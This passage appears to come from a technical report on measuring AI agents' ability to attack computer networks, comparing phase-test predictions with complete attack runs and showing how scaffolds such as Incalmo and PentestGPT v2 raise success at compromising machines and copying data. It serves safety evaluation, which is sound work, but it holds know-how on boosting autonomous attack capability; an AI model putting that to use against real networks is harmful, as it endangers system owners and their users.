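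Security evaluators could use the same method to investigate the Gemini results. They could take runs in which Gemini 3.7 Flash had just seen the value, copy the environment and the record of the run, and let each model continue from there. If Gemini 2.5 Flash still finished almost every time, the newer model's problem would be how it continues. If both models often failed, the likely cause would be something the newer model did earlier, such as cluttering the record. A conditional score alone can't distinguish these explanations.

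### From small environments to full ranges

The tasks in these experiments are much smaller than a complete attack on a cyber range. They run in containers with a few connected services and follow a known sequence. A run can take up to 120 model turns, compared with 300 in RangeBench. The medium task requires eight actions between seeing the value and using it. Shao and colleagues built the tasks to isolate particular causes of failure and caution that the results don't measure general ability to attack networks.

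Evaluators can do enough runs in small environments. At the roughly $85 that AISI estimated for a full run with Opus 4.6 on The Last Ones, 276 runs would cost about $23,000 for one model and one hint. With the usual ten runs, an evaluator may have only three or four that reach a late phase. From those, the evaluator could detect a complete change in where an agent fails, but couldn't score the phase precisely.

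Hints have also helped locate obstacles on larger ranges. In *AgentCyberRange*, giving agents the addresses of vulnerable web pages raised the share of web tasks they solved in at least one of three attempts by an average of 12 percentage points. Further hints about the vulnerabilities added only 3 points. Inside networks, vulnerability hints helped more than a map did, so the obstacle seems to differ between parts of an attack, even on the same collection of ranges. A hint could still harm one model without this showing in the averages, as would happen if the two Gemini results were averaged.

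On a full range, a run may also succeed by a route that avoids the gating checkpoint, and the product would not count that success. This is very unlikely in Controlled State Reuse, because an agent would have to guess a generated value.

Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues measured how much such routes can matter in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (2024). They gave GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo ten multi-step tasks, mostly from a benchmark for general AI assistants, with 100 complete runs per task and 100 attempts at each milestone. Each milestone attempt started from a state that an earlier successful attempt had produced, rather than from perfect inputs supplied by the evaluator, which could have distorted the results.

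The product of the milestone scores predicted the results of complete runs well when a run counted as a success only if the agent submitted every intermediate answer correctly and in order. The actual success rate fell outside the prediction's confidence interval on just one task. When only the final answer counted, the product underestimated the success rate, because the agents had found ways to reach the answer without going through every milestone. The actual rate fell outside the interval on seven of the ten tasks.

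An error in that direction is dangerous in a safety evaluation because it makes an agent look less capable than it is. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues exclude alternative routes from their model and list this as a limitation. Evaluators can reduce the problem by defining a checkpoint by what the agent can do, such as read the protected database, rather than how it got there. They can also count the successful runs that missed the checkpoint. If there are any, the route they took needs its own score.

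## How the software around the model changes the result

Checkpoints record how far an agent gets, but either the model or the scaffold around it can cause a failure. In CyberGym-E2E, Sonnet 4.5 found flaws nearly twice as often with one scaffold as with another, and in PentestEval, GPT-4o's success rate ranged from 3% to 39% across systems. The difference can be even greater on larger networks. Claude Sonnet 4 obtained something valuable on 3 of 40 simulated networks with a plain command line and on 37 with a purpose-built scaffold. How to interpret this increase depends on whether the scaffold helped the model organize its own work or did part of the attack for it.

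### What a long attack needs that a phase test doesn't

In a phase test, the evaluator chooses the target, supplies the access and keeps the task short. A complete attack also requires carrying passwords, addresses and working connections from one phase to the next, choosing the next target from dozens of machines, noticing when an approach is failing, and dividing a limited budget among everything worth trying. The model can do all this from its own running record, or the scaffold can do some of it, for example by storing discoveries in a database.

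Deng and colleagues measured how accuracy changes as the running record gets longer. They wrote 50 short security tasks with clear right answers and placed varying amounts of old but realistic tool output before the instructions. Three models from 2024 were right about 94% of the time when the context window (the text a model can take in at once) was up to 40% full. Accuracy fell to 78% at 60% full and 61% at 80% full. A phase test that starts from a clean record would give a score near 94%, even if the agent in a complete attack usually reached that phase with a nearly full window.

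Recovery from failure also matters more in long runs. On 13 machines that each required a complete attack, the original PentestGPT followed an approach for 12.4 steps on average before switching. Deng and colleagues' own system, PentestGPT v2, switched after 5.1 steps and made 2.6 successful switches per machine, compared with 0.4 for the original. A phase test with only one sensible approach would not reveal this difference.

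### Forty networks with and without Incalmo

*Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas et al., 2025) tests how much a scaffold can add on networks with many machines. It introduces MHBench, a set of 40 simulated networks with 22 to 50 machines each. The agent has to copy important data in 10 of the networks and gain full control of important machines in the other 30. Each network has 2 to 48 of these critical assets, and none has active defenders.

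Incalmo is a layer between the model and the network. The model chooses broad actions, such as scanning part of the network or moving to another machine, and ready-made programs carry them out. Incalmo also keeps a database of discoveries, suggests routes and maintains access to machines the agent has taken over.

For comparison, Singer and colleagues gave the model a plain command line and instructions written with a security expert. This setup performed best among several existing approaches in their preliminary tests. Both conditions used Claude Sonnet 4, with five runs per network and 75 minutes per run.

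| Result | Networks with the plain command line | Networks with Incalmo |
|---|---|---|
| At least one critical asset in at least one run | 3 | 37 |
| At least one critical asset in every run | 0 | 28 |
| At least half the critical assets, all runs combined | 0 | 21 |
| All the critical assets, all runs combined | 0 | 9 |

The headline comparison of 37 with 3 counts a network as a success if at least one of its five runs obtained at least one asset. The other published counts allow us to bound the success rate per run. With Incalmo, between 149 and 176 of the 200 runs (75% to 88%) obtained an asset, compared with between 3 and 12 (1.5% to 6%) with the command line. The scaffold therefore made a very large difference on this measure too. But obtaining every asset was much rarer, and the nine networks in the last row may include some where no single run did so.

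Incalmo didn't prevent every failure. Sometimes the model obtained one asset and stopped, although it could have queried Incalmo for other routes. The three networks where it obtained nothing required scans from both outside and inside, and the model didn't seem to account for possible differences between the results.

Singer and colleagues did not score the phases separately, so MHBench provides no prediction from combined phase scores to compare with these end-to-end results. The results show how much a scaffold can change performance on a range, but not how much a scaffold would reduce any mismatch between predicted and actual performance.

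### What happened when parts of the layer were missing

Singer and colleagues repeated the experiment on 10 of the networks with 10 models and removed parts of Incalmo to see which ones mattered. With all of Incalmo in place, the models succeeded on 6 to 9 of the 10 networks. Each model succeeded on one to five fewer when it could no longer consult the database or the suggested routes, which help with memory and choosing targets. The ready-made programs still used both in this version.

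In another version, the models had the database and suggested routes but had to choose from 19 small actions instead of five broad tasks. No model succeeded on any network. The small actions mirrored those the ready-made programs used, so the models had working exploits but apparently couldn't combine the actions reliably. Limiting the models to these actions may also have hurt their performance, since large models with a plain command line had succeeded on two of the 10 networks.

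Finally, the researchers let Claude Sonnet 3.5 carry out the five broad tasks itself on three networks, with up to 10 interactions per task. It never succeeded when it carried out all five. When it carried out only one and programs did the rest, its success depended on the task. For example, it succeeded on all three networks when it handled only movement between machines.

This last comparison resembles the one between phase tests and a complete attack. When the model takes over only one task at a time, it receives reliable results from the earlier steps, much like the ideal input in a phase test. But the model's failure at the complete attack doesn't prove that the tasks interfere with one another. Singer and colleagues list four tasks on which the model showed promise, but searching a machine for data and passwords is not among them. If the model usually failed at that task, it would fail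 the whole attack however well it did on the other four.

Incalmo also made models look more alike. Small models with Incalmo together succeeded on 9 of the 10 networks, compared with 2 for larger models without it. An evaluator who used Incalmo to compare how well models exploit weaknesses would miss much of the difference, because its programs do the exploiting for every model.

### Newer models without the layer

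All the models in these experiments now have several successors. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* reports tests on nine of the Incalmo ranges in which models had only a command line and standard security tools. At least one Claude model obtained a critical asset on four of the ranges, and none did on the other five. The four included a type of network where no earlier Claude model had succeeded without the layer.

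Anthropic also published a comparison on one range modeled on the 2017 breach of the credit bureau Equifax. With a plain command line, Sonnet 3.5 searched its own machine, concluded that the environment was too restricted and stopped before finding the target network. With the Incalmo layer, the same model copied data from all 48 databases. Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in two of five runs with only the command line, which gives an exact 95% confidence interval of about 5% to 85% for its success rate (calculated for this report). Sonnet 4.5 was not tested with Incalmo in this comparison, so the results don't show how much Incalmo still helped the newer model.

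The system card concludes from the ranges that specialized scaffolds become less necessary as models improve, and later results support this. *AIs Are Getting Better at Finding and Exploiting Security Vulnerabilities* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Anthropic's account of Claude models attacking networks of dozens of machines with standard open-source tools. Claude Mythos Preview later completed 3 of 10 attacks on AISI's range The Last Ones with a standard scaffold. However, that scaffold still did one of the four jobs of a long attack, condensing old material.

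It is harder to accept the other conclusion, that failure on five ranges shows a critical gap in the model's ability to attack on its own and so greatly reduces the risk it poses. Anthropic had reported in June 2025 that older models with Incalmo fully compromised 5 of 10 networks and partly compromised 4 others. If the nine later ranges came from those ten, older models with Incalmo had already at least partly compromised at least four of the five ranges where every model later failed without it. Singer and colleagues have published Incalmo's code, so an attacker wouldn't have to build it. The failures show what the model couldn't do with a plain command line, but Anthropic would also need the results with Incalmo to estimate the risk.

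### Two hundred failed runs

Deng and colleagues examined the records of 40 failed runs from each of five penetration-testing systems to find the causes of failure. They sampled the runs proportionally across tests. Two researchers classified the failures independently, then settled their disagreements through discussion.

A failure counted as a capability gap if the agent described the right approach but couldn't carry it out, for example because it lacked a tool or used the wrong syntax. It counted as a planning or state failure if the agent had already used its tools successfully but then lost its way. Capability gaps made up 42% of the failures. The other 58% were planning or state failures: forgetting earlier discoveries (18%), committing too early to one approach (16%), gathering information without ever acting on it (12%) and failing to connect steps that had worked separately (12%).

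The mix of failure types changed with the length of the attack. On isolated web tasks of one to three steps, 68% of failures were capability gaps. GOAD is a public practice network of five Windows machines where attacks take 5 to 10 steps, and 79% of failures there were planning or state failures. An evaluator who saw only the web tasks would therefore learn mostly about tool use, while the network results depended mostly on planning and managing state.

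A run whose failure is classified as a capability gap might still have failed with better tools. Deng and colleagues gave PentestGPT the tool documentation it was missing, and its completion rate on the web tasks rose from 27% to 38%. If 68% of its failures had been capability gaps and the documentation had fixed them all, the rate would have risen to about 77% (27% plus 68% of the remaining 73%). The documentation may have left some gaps, but a run can also contain several faults. For example, an agent that gets past a syntax error may later fail because it forgets a password.

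### Adding functions to the same model

The researchers also added the components of PentestGPT v2 one at a time, using GPT-5.2 in extended reasoning mode. These experiments are better evidence about causes than the classification is, because the model stays the same.

| Scaffold | 104 web tasks completed | 13 single machines taken over | GOAD machines taken over, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain command line | 54% | 8 | 2 |
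| Tool interfaces and reference material added | 68% | 9 | 2 |
| Planning based on estimated difficulty added | 77% | 11 | 3 |
| Memory outside the context window added | 85% | 12 | 4 |

Better tools raised the score on isolated tasks by 14 percentage points but didn't help the agent take over any more machines on GOAD. A composite prediction based on tasks like these would rise while the network result stayed the same. Planning and memory, which were added later, also improved the isolated results, and each helped the agent take over one more machine on GOAD. As in CyberGym-E2E, a scaffold can improve isolated results more than complete attacks.

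GOAD is a single network of five machines, so each machine represents 20 percentage points. The researchers added the components in a fixed order, so memory might have helped less without the new planning system, or more without the new tools. The complete system made about 18% more model calls on GOAD than the older systems did on average, which could account for a small part of its advantage.

The older scaffolds gave GPT-5.2 little or no advantage. With each of the four, it completed 50% to 61% of the web tasks and took over one or two GOAD machines, compared with 54% and two machines with a plain command line. Deng and colleagues argue that these scaffolds compensated for weaknesses of earlier models, such as short context windows and poor knowledge of security tools. The planning and memory components that Deng and colleagues built still helped GPT-5.2, but newer models have since replaced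 it too, and the components might help those models less.

*From Capabilities to Performance* (Huang, Dave and colleagues, 2025) tested five additions aimed at particular functions of a scaffold: shared memory, messaging between components, selective use of tools, planning that adapts to errors, and real-time monitoring. It found that in systems made of several cooperating components, these additions significantly improved performance, especially on complex, multi-step and real-time tasks. The models included GPT-4, so the size of the improvements is now mainly of historical interest.

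Huang and colleagues' results without the additions also show that a phase score can depend on the scaffold. Every system scored zero on tasks that required intercepting network traffic as it passed. The researchers say this was partly because the systems read text descriptions of the network and couldn't respond quickly to events. A model in such a system could identify the right steps and still fail every attempt.

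People also did some of the scaffold's work in these tests. On tasks involving Windows company networks, the researchers counted 20 human interventions for the AutoAttacker system and none for GPT-4. Evaluators who compare such scores with autonomous range runs have to account for this help, because a long attack requires recovering from errors, and a person who corrects a command or restarts a stuck agent does that for the agent.

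### Contests between models and scaffolds

*Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* includes contests in which two teams of AI agents attack each other's systems while defending their own. It reports that matching the model and scaffold well can change performance in these contests by up to a factor of 2.6. Alias Robotics, the company behind the benchmark, developed all the contests internally and also makes the scaffold CAI and the models alias0 and alias1, which appear in the rankings. Independent tests would be valuable before anyone relies on these rankings.

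In one comparison, each model ran in its own scaffold. Alias1 in CAI won 30% of its matches, tied 50% and lost 20%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Claude Code won 20%, tied 50% and lost 30%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in Gemini CLI lost every match. Because the model and the scaffold changed together, the results can't separate their effects.

In the benchmark's separate ranking of models, alias1 won 25% of its matches. But that ranking used 10 machines, while the comparison of complete agents used only two, both in the easiest category, so the change from 25% to 30% doesn't measure the effect of a scaffold. To measure that effect, Alias Robotics would have to run each model in each scaffold on the same machines against the same opponents.

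### Whether to tune a scaffold to the range

Evaluators disagree about how much work to put into a scaffold before testing a model. A weak scaffold can make a dangerous model look harmless, as a plain command line could have done on MHBench. A scaffold tuned to a particular range can produce a result that doesn't carry over to other networks.

Anthropic acknowledged that some of Incalmo's tools were built with the first ten networks in mind, and that attackers would need new tools to threaten real networks. Later results provide some evidence that Incalmo's benefit wasn't limited to those ten. Thirty of the 40 networks in MHBench have computer-generated layouts, and we can calculate that Sonnet 4 with Incalmo must have obtained an asset on at least 27 of those 30. But the same team built the networks and Incalmo, which relies on a library of known exploits. The new layouts have weaknesses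 that the library covers, so they test only part of what a scaffold would face elsewhere.

Cochise, one of the five systems that Deng and colleagues studied, was designed for Windows company networks like GOAD. With GPT-5, it took over two GOAD machines, while each of the other systems took over one. On the 13 single machines, Cochise took over four with every model, while the other systems improved from between four and six with GPT-4o to between six and eight with newer models. If GOAD were the only test, Cochise would look like the best way to bring out a model's abilities, but using it on the single machines would hide most of the improvement between models.

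PentestGPT v2 could have a milder version of this problem. Deng and colleagues chose its settings using machines outside the test set, which is good practice. But they also used a separate copy of GOAD, a public practice network, to study how well models estimate the remaining steps and how they handle long records, so GOAD wasn't a new network. Better evidence of transfer comes from a live competition, where the system took control of 10 of 13 newly released machines whose solutions weren't public. But those were single machines, so they didn't test movement through a network.

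A rule that helps on most targets can cause failures on others. PentestGPT v2 took over 12 of 13 machines. On the remaining one, it abandoned the right approach because three failed attempts made that approach look hopeless. If the researchers had set the limit on failed attempts to suit that machine, they might have chosen a higher one, and the system might have wasted more effort on the other machines.

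Evaluators can measure both problems if they tune the scaffold on one group of networks, freeze its settings and then test it on networks that another team has built with different weaknesses. They would also run the same model with a plain scaffold on both groups. In an invented example, the tuned scaffold raises success from 10% to 60% on the first group but only from 10% to 25% on the second, so 15 of the 50 points carried over. Without the plain scaffold's results on both groups, evaluators couldn't tell whether the second group was simply harder.

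### Separating a scaffolding gap from a missing skill

A large improvement from a new scaffold doesn't by itself show a scaffolding gap. If a model can't perform the phases, the composite prediction is already low and there may be no mismatch to remove. Here are invented results for two models:

| Test | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Composite prediction from phase tests, plain scaffold | 60% | 3% |
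| Complete runs, plain scaffold | 10% | 3% |
| Complete runs, scaffold that adds only memory and budget control | 50% | 4% |
| Complete runs, scaffold whose programs also carry out the phases | 90% | 90% |

Model A can perform the phases but loses track of a long attack, so adding memory and budget control recovers 40 of the 50 missing points. Model B lacks the skills and succeeds only when programs perform the phases for it. An evaluator who tested only the plain scaffold and the scaffold that performs the phases would see both models gain at least 80 points and couldn't tell them apart.

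Singer and colleagues' main comparison has this limitation because Incalmo adds both kinds of help at once. In their test with model-run tasks, Sonnet 3.5 failed on all three networks even with Incalmo's other services, which suggests that it lacked some of the necessary skills. But the limit of 10 interactions per task could also have caused some of those failures. Testing each task in isolation, with a plain scaffold and a higher limit, would help to settle this.

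The evaluator should also repeat the phase tests with the scaffold that adds memory and budget control. If the phase scores also rise, part of the improvement in complete runs comes from better performance within phases, and the evaluator needs to recalculate the composite prediction to see how much mismatch remains. The model, budget and starting information must stay the same across all tests. Otherwise, a scaffold that allows more attempts could be mistaken for one that improves memory.

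## Which mismatch points to which cause

When complete runs disagree with a composite prediction, the scaffold is only one possible explanation. The direction of the error narrows the possible causes if the scores in the prediction can properly be combined. In most cases so far, they can be combined only partly or not at all.

| Case | Scores multiplied | Same model, scaffold and budget? | Prediction | Likeliest cause |
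|---|---|---|---|---|
| SaferAI's ransomware model | Experts' probabilities for each tactic | No runs to match | Untested | None to assign |
| CyberGym-E2E, older models | Rate of finding flaws, patch-only score | Model and scaffold, but not budget | Slightly too high for four of five agents | Uncertain, partly because the two tests involve different flaws |
| CyberGym-E2E, newer models | The same | The same | Too low in all four comparisons | Easier tasks reach the patching phase |
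| PentestEval | Overlap, ranking and exploit scores | Model only | Far too low | Scores that are not probabilities, and retries |
| RangeBench | First machine's success rate, cubed | Yes, all from the same runs | Too low for all four models | Shared causes, or easier later machines |
| AISI's range The Last Ones | Score on unrelated expert tasks, to the 32nd power | Model, but not budget | Far too low | The expert tasks are much larger than the steps |
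| Two Gemini Flash models | Newer model's discovery rate, older model's success afterward | Scaffold and budget, but not model | Far too high | A score from another model |
| Højmark and colleagues, ten general tasks | Milestone scores | Yes, the same agent | Close if every milestone must be passed, too low if only the answer counts | Alternative routes |
| Incalmo | None, complete runs only | Model, with the scaffold changed on purpose | None | None to assign |

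The largest errors come from scores that measured the wrong thing or the wrong model, so an evaluator should check what each score measures, for which agent and under which limits, before concluding anything about how the phases affect one another.

### Predictions that are too low

If complete runs succeed more often than predicted, these are the main candidates.

| Cause | Extra run that would test it |
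|---|---|
| Shared causes, such as easy networks or refusals | Run each phase and the whole attack several times on each network. Count refusals separately, and multiply within each network before averaging |
| Alternative routes | Grade the same complete runs twice, once on the final objective and once on every checkpoint in order |
| Retries | Repeat the phase tests with as many tries, and as much feedback, as the range allows |
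| Scores that are not probabilities | Pass each phase's output to the next phase and record whether that phase can use it |
| Knowledge gained in earlier phases | Start a later phase with and without the record of the earlier ones |

Shared causes show up in repeated runs. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), which tests coding agents as they keep building on their own code, gave each model four runs on each of 69 tasks. Claude Fable 5.1 completed 17.8% of its runs. If all the tasks had been equally hard for it, it would have solved about 54% of them at least once (calculated from its completion rate), but it solved only 24.6% because its successes were concentrated on a few tasks. Gemini 4 Argon completed 10.1% of its runs and solved 27.5% of the tasks at least once, much closer to the 35% that equal difficulty would give. Milletarì and Kundu point out that a task's difficulty depends on the agent attempting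 it, so an evaluator can't measure this clustering with one model and apply the result to another.

Højmark and colleagues did the double grading in the table, using tasks they had chosen because the parts follow in sequence. They expect the underestimate to be worse when the parts can be completed in any order, as in a crossword. Many networks are like that, since an intruder can often collect passwords and map machines in either order.

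Retries help most when the agent can see what went wrong. *Imaging-101* (2026) asked coding agents to write programs that reconstruct scientific images, and tested the plan and the separate functions as well as the finished program. The plan and the functions were both correct on only 7 of 57 tasks, yet 17 finished programs passed (counts calculated from the published rates). Twelve of those 17 had failed at least one component test. During complete runs, the agents could see what to fix from error messages and poor reconstructions, but they got no such feedback in the component tests.

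Attacks also give an agent feedback, such as whether a login worked. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that a larger budget seems to help most where agents can check their own work, for example by testing an exploit. A phase test that hides the result of each attempt will probably underestimate an agent that can use this feedback.

### Predictions that are too high

When aggregated phase scores are higher than the end-to-end results, most causes involve something that the evaluator supplied in the phase tests but the agent had to manage for itself in the complete run.

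| Cause | Extra run that would test it |
|---|---|
| Ideal inputs | Start the later phase from the agent's own results instead of the evaluator's |
| Dependencies between parts of the network | Run a scripted attack, known to work on each part, through the whole network |
| Lost state | Start from the same point with the agent's full record, then with a short accurate summary |
| Exhausted budget | Repeat complete runs at several limits, and phase tests with only what a complete run has left |
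| Steps between phases that no test covers | Run two neighboring phases as one test |

AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs grows with the time a skilled person would need, raised to a power of roughly 0.7 to 1.0. This implies that an attack with four phases that would each take a person equally long needs about 2.6 to 4 times as many tokens as one phase. A token limit that is generous for a phase test could therefore end most complete runs early. The limit can also lower isolated scores, since models solved about 8% of AISI's isolated tasks only with 10 million tokens or more. If success is still rising at the highest limit tested, the measured success rate is a lower bound on what the agent could achieve with more tokens.

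Dependencies are a property of the network, so evaluators can check for them before testing a model. *RangeFactory* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an independent audit of 150 RangeBench networks. In 146 of them, the vulnerabilities still behaved as they had in their original environments. Without such checks, an evaluator could blame a model for failing an attack that nobody could complete.

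The last test in the table is useful when the evaluator doesn't know what is missing. Two phases that score 0.8 and 0.7 separately should succeed together 56% of the time. If the agent succeeds in only 35% of runs that cover both, the problem lies in the transition, perhaps because the agent has to choose the next target itself. Starting the second phase from the agent's own results, but with the target named, would separate the effect of that choice from the effect of input quality.

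A phase test can also be too easy to pass. Shi and colleagues note that the patching task in SEC-bench, another security benchmark, doesn't check whether the program still works after the repair. A prediction of complete repairs based on that score would be too high even if the agent performed identically in both settings.

### ChainWorld: separate desktop tasks in one session

A low score on the whole task is a mismatch only if it differs from the score predicted from the phases, because multiplying phase scores can give a low result even when the phases don't interfere with each other. Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais (2026), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, reviewed 27 papers on agents and concluded that competence at sub-skills doesn't reliably add up to success at the whole task. In one of their examples, only 0.6% of GPT-4's travel plans met every constraint, although it met individual constraints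 far more often. But ten independent constraints, each met 60% of the time, would also all be met in about 0.6% of plans (0.6^10 ≈ 0.006).

*ChainWorld* (Siu, Sharma and colleagues, June 2026) is a benchmark that allows this comparison outside security. It joins tasks from OSWorld, a public test in which agents operate a desktop computer, into 347 chains of two to four tasks. Agents received each chain both with all the tasks in one prompt and with one task revealed at a time. The total step limit was the same in both cases, at 75 steps per task.

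The tasks in a chain depend on one another much less than the phases of an attack do. An earlier task must not destroy anything a later one needs, and the method favors, but doesn't require, pairs in which one task uses a file the other produced. A language model then checked only whether one person could plausibly have requested all the tasks, and rejected 9 of 389 candidate chains. Each task keeps its own setup and success check, so an agent can fail the first and still complete the second, whereas an intruder who never gets past the first machine can't complete the later phases.

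The predictions in the table below are calculated by raising a model's average task success to the power of each chain's length, then averaging over the 119 chains of two tasks, 94 of three and 134 of four. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Task success, all at once | Predicted chains | Completed chains | Task success, one at a time | Predicted chains | Completed chains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
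| GPT 5.5 | 49 | 14 | 15 | 63 | 26 | 31 |
| Opus 4.7 | 32 | 5 | 11 | 50 | 14 | 17 |
| Kimi 2.5 | 23 | 2 | 5 | 41 | 9 | 10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 1 | 3 | 23 | 2 | 2 |

Siu and colleagues found a substantial gap between progress on tasks and completion of chains. Multiplying the task success rates, which assumes the tasks are independent, predicts about as large a gap or a somewhat larger one. Only two of the predictions fall outside the published 95% intervals for chain completion, those for Opus 4.7 and Kimi 2.5 with all tasks at once. In both cases the model completed more chains than predicted, which is consistent with the tasks sharing causes of success or failure.

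This doesn't show that chaining is harmless, because the task success rates come from the chains themselves. If a long session made every task harder, the rates would already reflect that effect. To measure the effect, someone would have to run the same tasks separately with the same scaffold and step limit. Siu and colleagues plot GPT 5.5's published OSWorld score for context, but caution that it doesn't cover a matched set of tasks.

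The failures suggest that part of the problem is ordinary unreliability. A language model classified 320 failed runs by main cause, and in 60% of them the agent's output was roughly right but had a wrong detail. Testing the same task separately could catch such errors. Problems managing the session were more common when tasks arrived one at a time. In 22% of the failures in that setting, the agent left several tasks partly finished, and in another 15% it had almost stopped working by the later tasks.

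The way tasks were presented also changed the scores used in the prediction. Revealing the tasks one at a time raised GPT 5.5's chain completion from 15% to 31%, but the prediction rose almost as much, from 14% to 26%, so most of the improvement came from greater success on the tasks. If an evaluator had measured task success with the tasks revealed one at a time, but chain completion without doing so, the prediction would have been 26% and the result 15%. That difference might have looked like interference between tasks.

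The two presentations also differ in when the checks happen. With one task at a time, the evaluator checks each task immediately, so later damage to it doesn't count, whereas with all tasks at once, everything has to be right at the end. Cyber evaluators also have to choose when to verify checkpoints, since an agent may gain access to a machine and lose that access before needing it.

### When opposite errors cancel

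With all tasks at once, GPT 5.5 completed 14% of chains overall, close to the predicted 15%, but the match is much worse by chain length. The model completed 24%, 4% and 13% of chains with two, three and four tasks, against predictions of 24%, 12% and 6%. The prediction is too high for three tasks and too low for four, and these errors nearly cancel in the total. Siu and colleagues caution that the mix of tasks may explain the odd pattern, which comes from a single run on each chain. Even so, the close match in the total doesn't show that tasks succeed independently.

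Errors can also cancel within a single attack. Lost state might halve success on one phase while a second try elsewhere makes up the difference. The prediction would then match the end-to-end result only as long as both errors stayed the same size. A new scaffold, or a network that locks accounts after a failed login, would change one error without the other. A match therefore needs to be checked phase by phase, as a mismatch does.

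### A procedure for checking a prediction

An evaluator who wants to use phase scores for a particular kind of attack could proceed like this.

1. Fix the list of phases, and the model version, scaffold, starting information, budget and definition of success for every test.
2. Test each phase from prepared states and record a yes or no for each attempt.
3. Multiply the scores and record the prediction, with its interval, before anyone runs the agent on the range.
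4. Confirm with a scripted attack that the range can be completed. Then run the agent from the beginning, with checkpoints at the same boundaries as the phase tests.
5. Save the states in which the agent finishes each phase, and start new runs from a random selection of them.
6. From those same states, replace one input at a time with a correct one. If a replacement involves sending the agent a message, compare it with a neutral message and with none, as in the hint experiments.
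7. Change the scaffold, then repeat the phase tests as well as the runs from saved states and the complete runs.

Random selection matters because an evaluator who picks only tidy states is again giving the agent ideal input. Random selection is enough to estimate average success, but not to give the guarantee that Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues want, because a sample can miss rare histories after which the agent does unusually well.

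They also prove that when success is very rare, the most efficient design for the phase tests gives equal numbers of attempts to all the milestones that remain hard within the attacker's budget, and almost none to the others. When scores are middling, the weakest phase contributes most of the uncertainty and should get extra attempts.

### A worked example

Suppose an attack has four phases, and an agent attempts each phase 60 times and succeeds 54, 48, 42 and 48 times. The phase scores are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.8, and their product is about 40%. These counts and the later ones are invented, and the other figures are calculated from them.

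The prediction has a standard error of 5.3 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of about 30% to 51%. Sixty complete runs with the same success rate would have a standard error of 6.3 points. Højmark and colleagues prove that using milestones almost always lowers the standard error when each milestone gets as many attempts as there would be complete runs. Milestones don't reduce bias, so the prediction can be wrong even when its interval is narrow.

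The evaluator then runs the range, and the agent completes 12 of 60 attacks, or 20% (exact interval about 11% to 32%). This interval slightly overlaps the one for the prediction, but the predicted and observed rates are 2.7 standard errors apart, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p is about 0.006). Because the prediction is too high, the first causes to check are ideal inputs, dependencies, lost state, the budget or an untested step.

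Checkpoints after each phase narrow the search for the cause of a mismatch. Of the 60 runs, 54 complete the first phase, 43 the second, 16 the third and 12 the fourth. The conditional phase scores, which count only the runs that reached each phase, are therefore 0.90, 0.80, 0.37 and 0.75. The largest loss is in phase three, where 27 of the 48 unsuccessful runs fail.

The evaluator saves the states of the 43 runs that completed phase two and starts 60 new attempts at phase three from them, each with the agent's own record and remaining budget. The agent succeeds in 24 attempts, a rate of 0.4, compared with 0.7 from the prepared state. Replacing 0.7 with 0.4 in the product gives 23%, which fits the observed 20%. The agent therefore does worse when it starts from its own earlier state, but the cause could lie in the condition of the network, the agent's findings, its running record or its remaining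 budget.

The evaluator can change the budget, the agent's list of machines and the length of its record separately. Suppose that restoring the full budget and correcting the list make no difference, but success rises to 0.66 when the evaluator replaces the long record with a short summary of the same findings. In that case, the agent had the information it needed but lost track of it.

Next, the evaluator adds a scaffold that keeps such a summary automatically. The agent then completes phase three from the saved states in 39 of 60 attempts (0.65), which raises the prediction to 37%. If phase three still scores 0.7 from the prepared state with the new scaffold, most of the mismatch was a scaffolding gap, because the change recovers about 14 of the 17 points lost. If the isolated score also rises, the evaluator has to recalculate the prediction before measuring the gap.

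The phase three score might instead stay at 0.4 with the new scaffold. The evaluator could then run the scripted attack from the saved states. If the script also fails, the earlier phases have probably changed the network, for example by crashing a service. If the script succeeds, the network still allows the attack. The evaluator could then start a second model from the same states to test whether the problem is how the first model continues.

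Complete runs with the new scaffold are still necessary, because it could help in phase three and cause problems in other phases. But finding the cause takes less testing if each attempt covers only phase three. At the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, detecting the rise from 0.4 to 0.65 in that phase takes about 60 attempts with each scaffold, while detecting a rise from 23% to 37% in end-to-end success takes about 155 complete runs with each.

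Suppose the range had allowed two tries at phase three, while the phase tests allowed only one. With the old scaffold, each try had a 0.4 chance of success, so at least one of two independent tries would succeed 64% of the time, and the whole attack would succeed 37% of the time. The evaluator might have seen 22 completions in 60 runs, close to the predicted 40%, and not investigated further. On a network that blocked the agent after one failed try, the same agent would complete the attack only 23% of the time.
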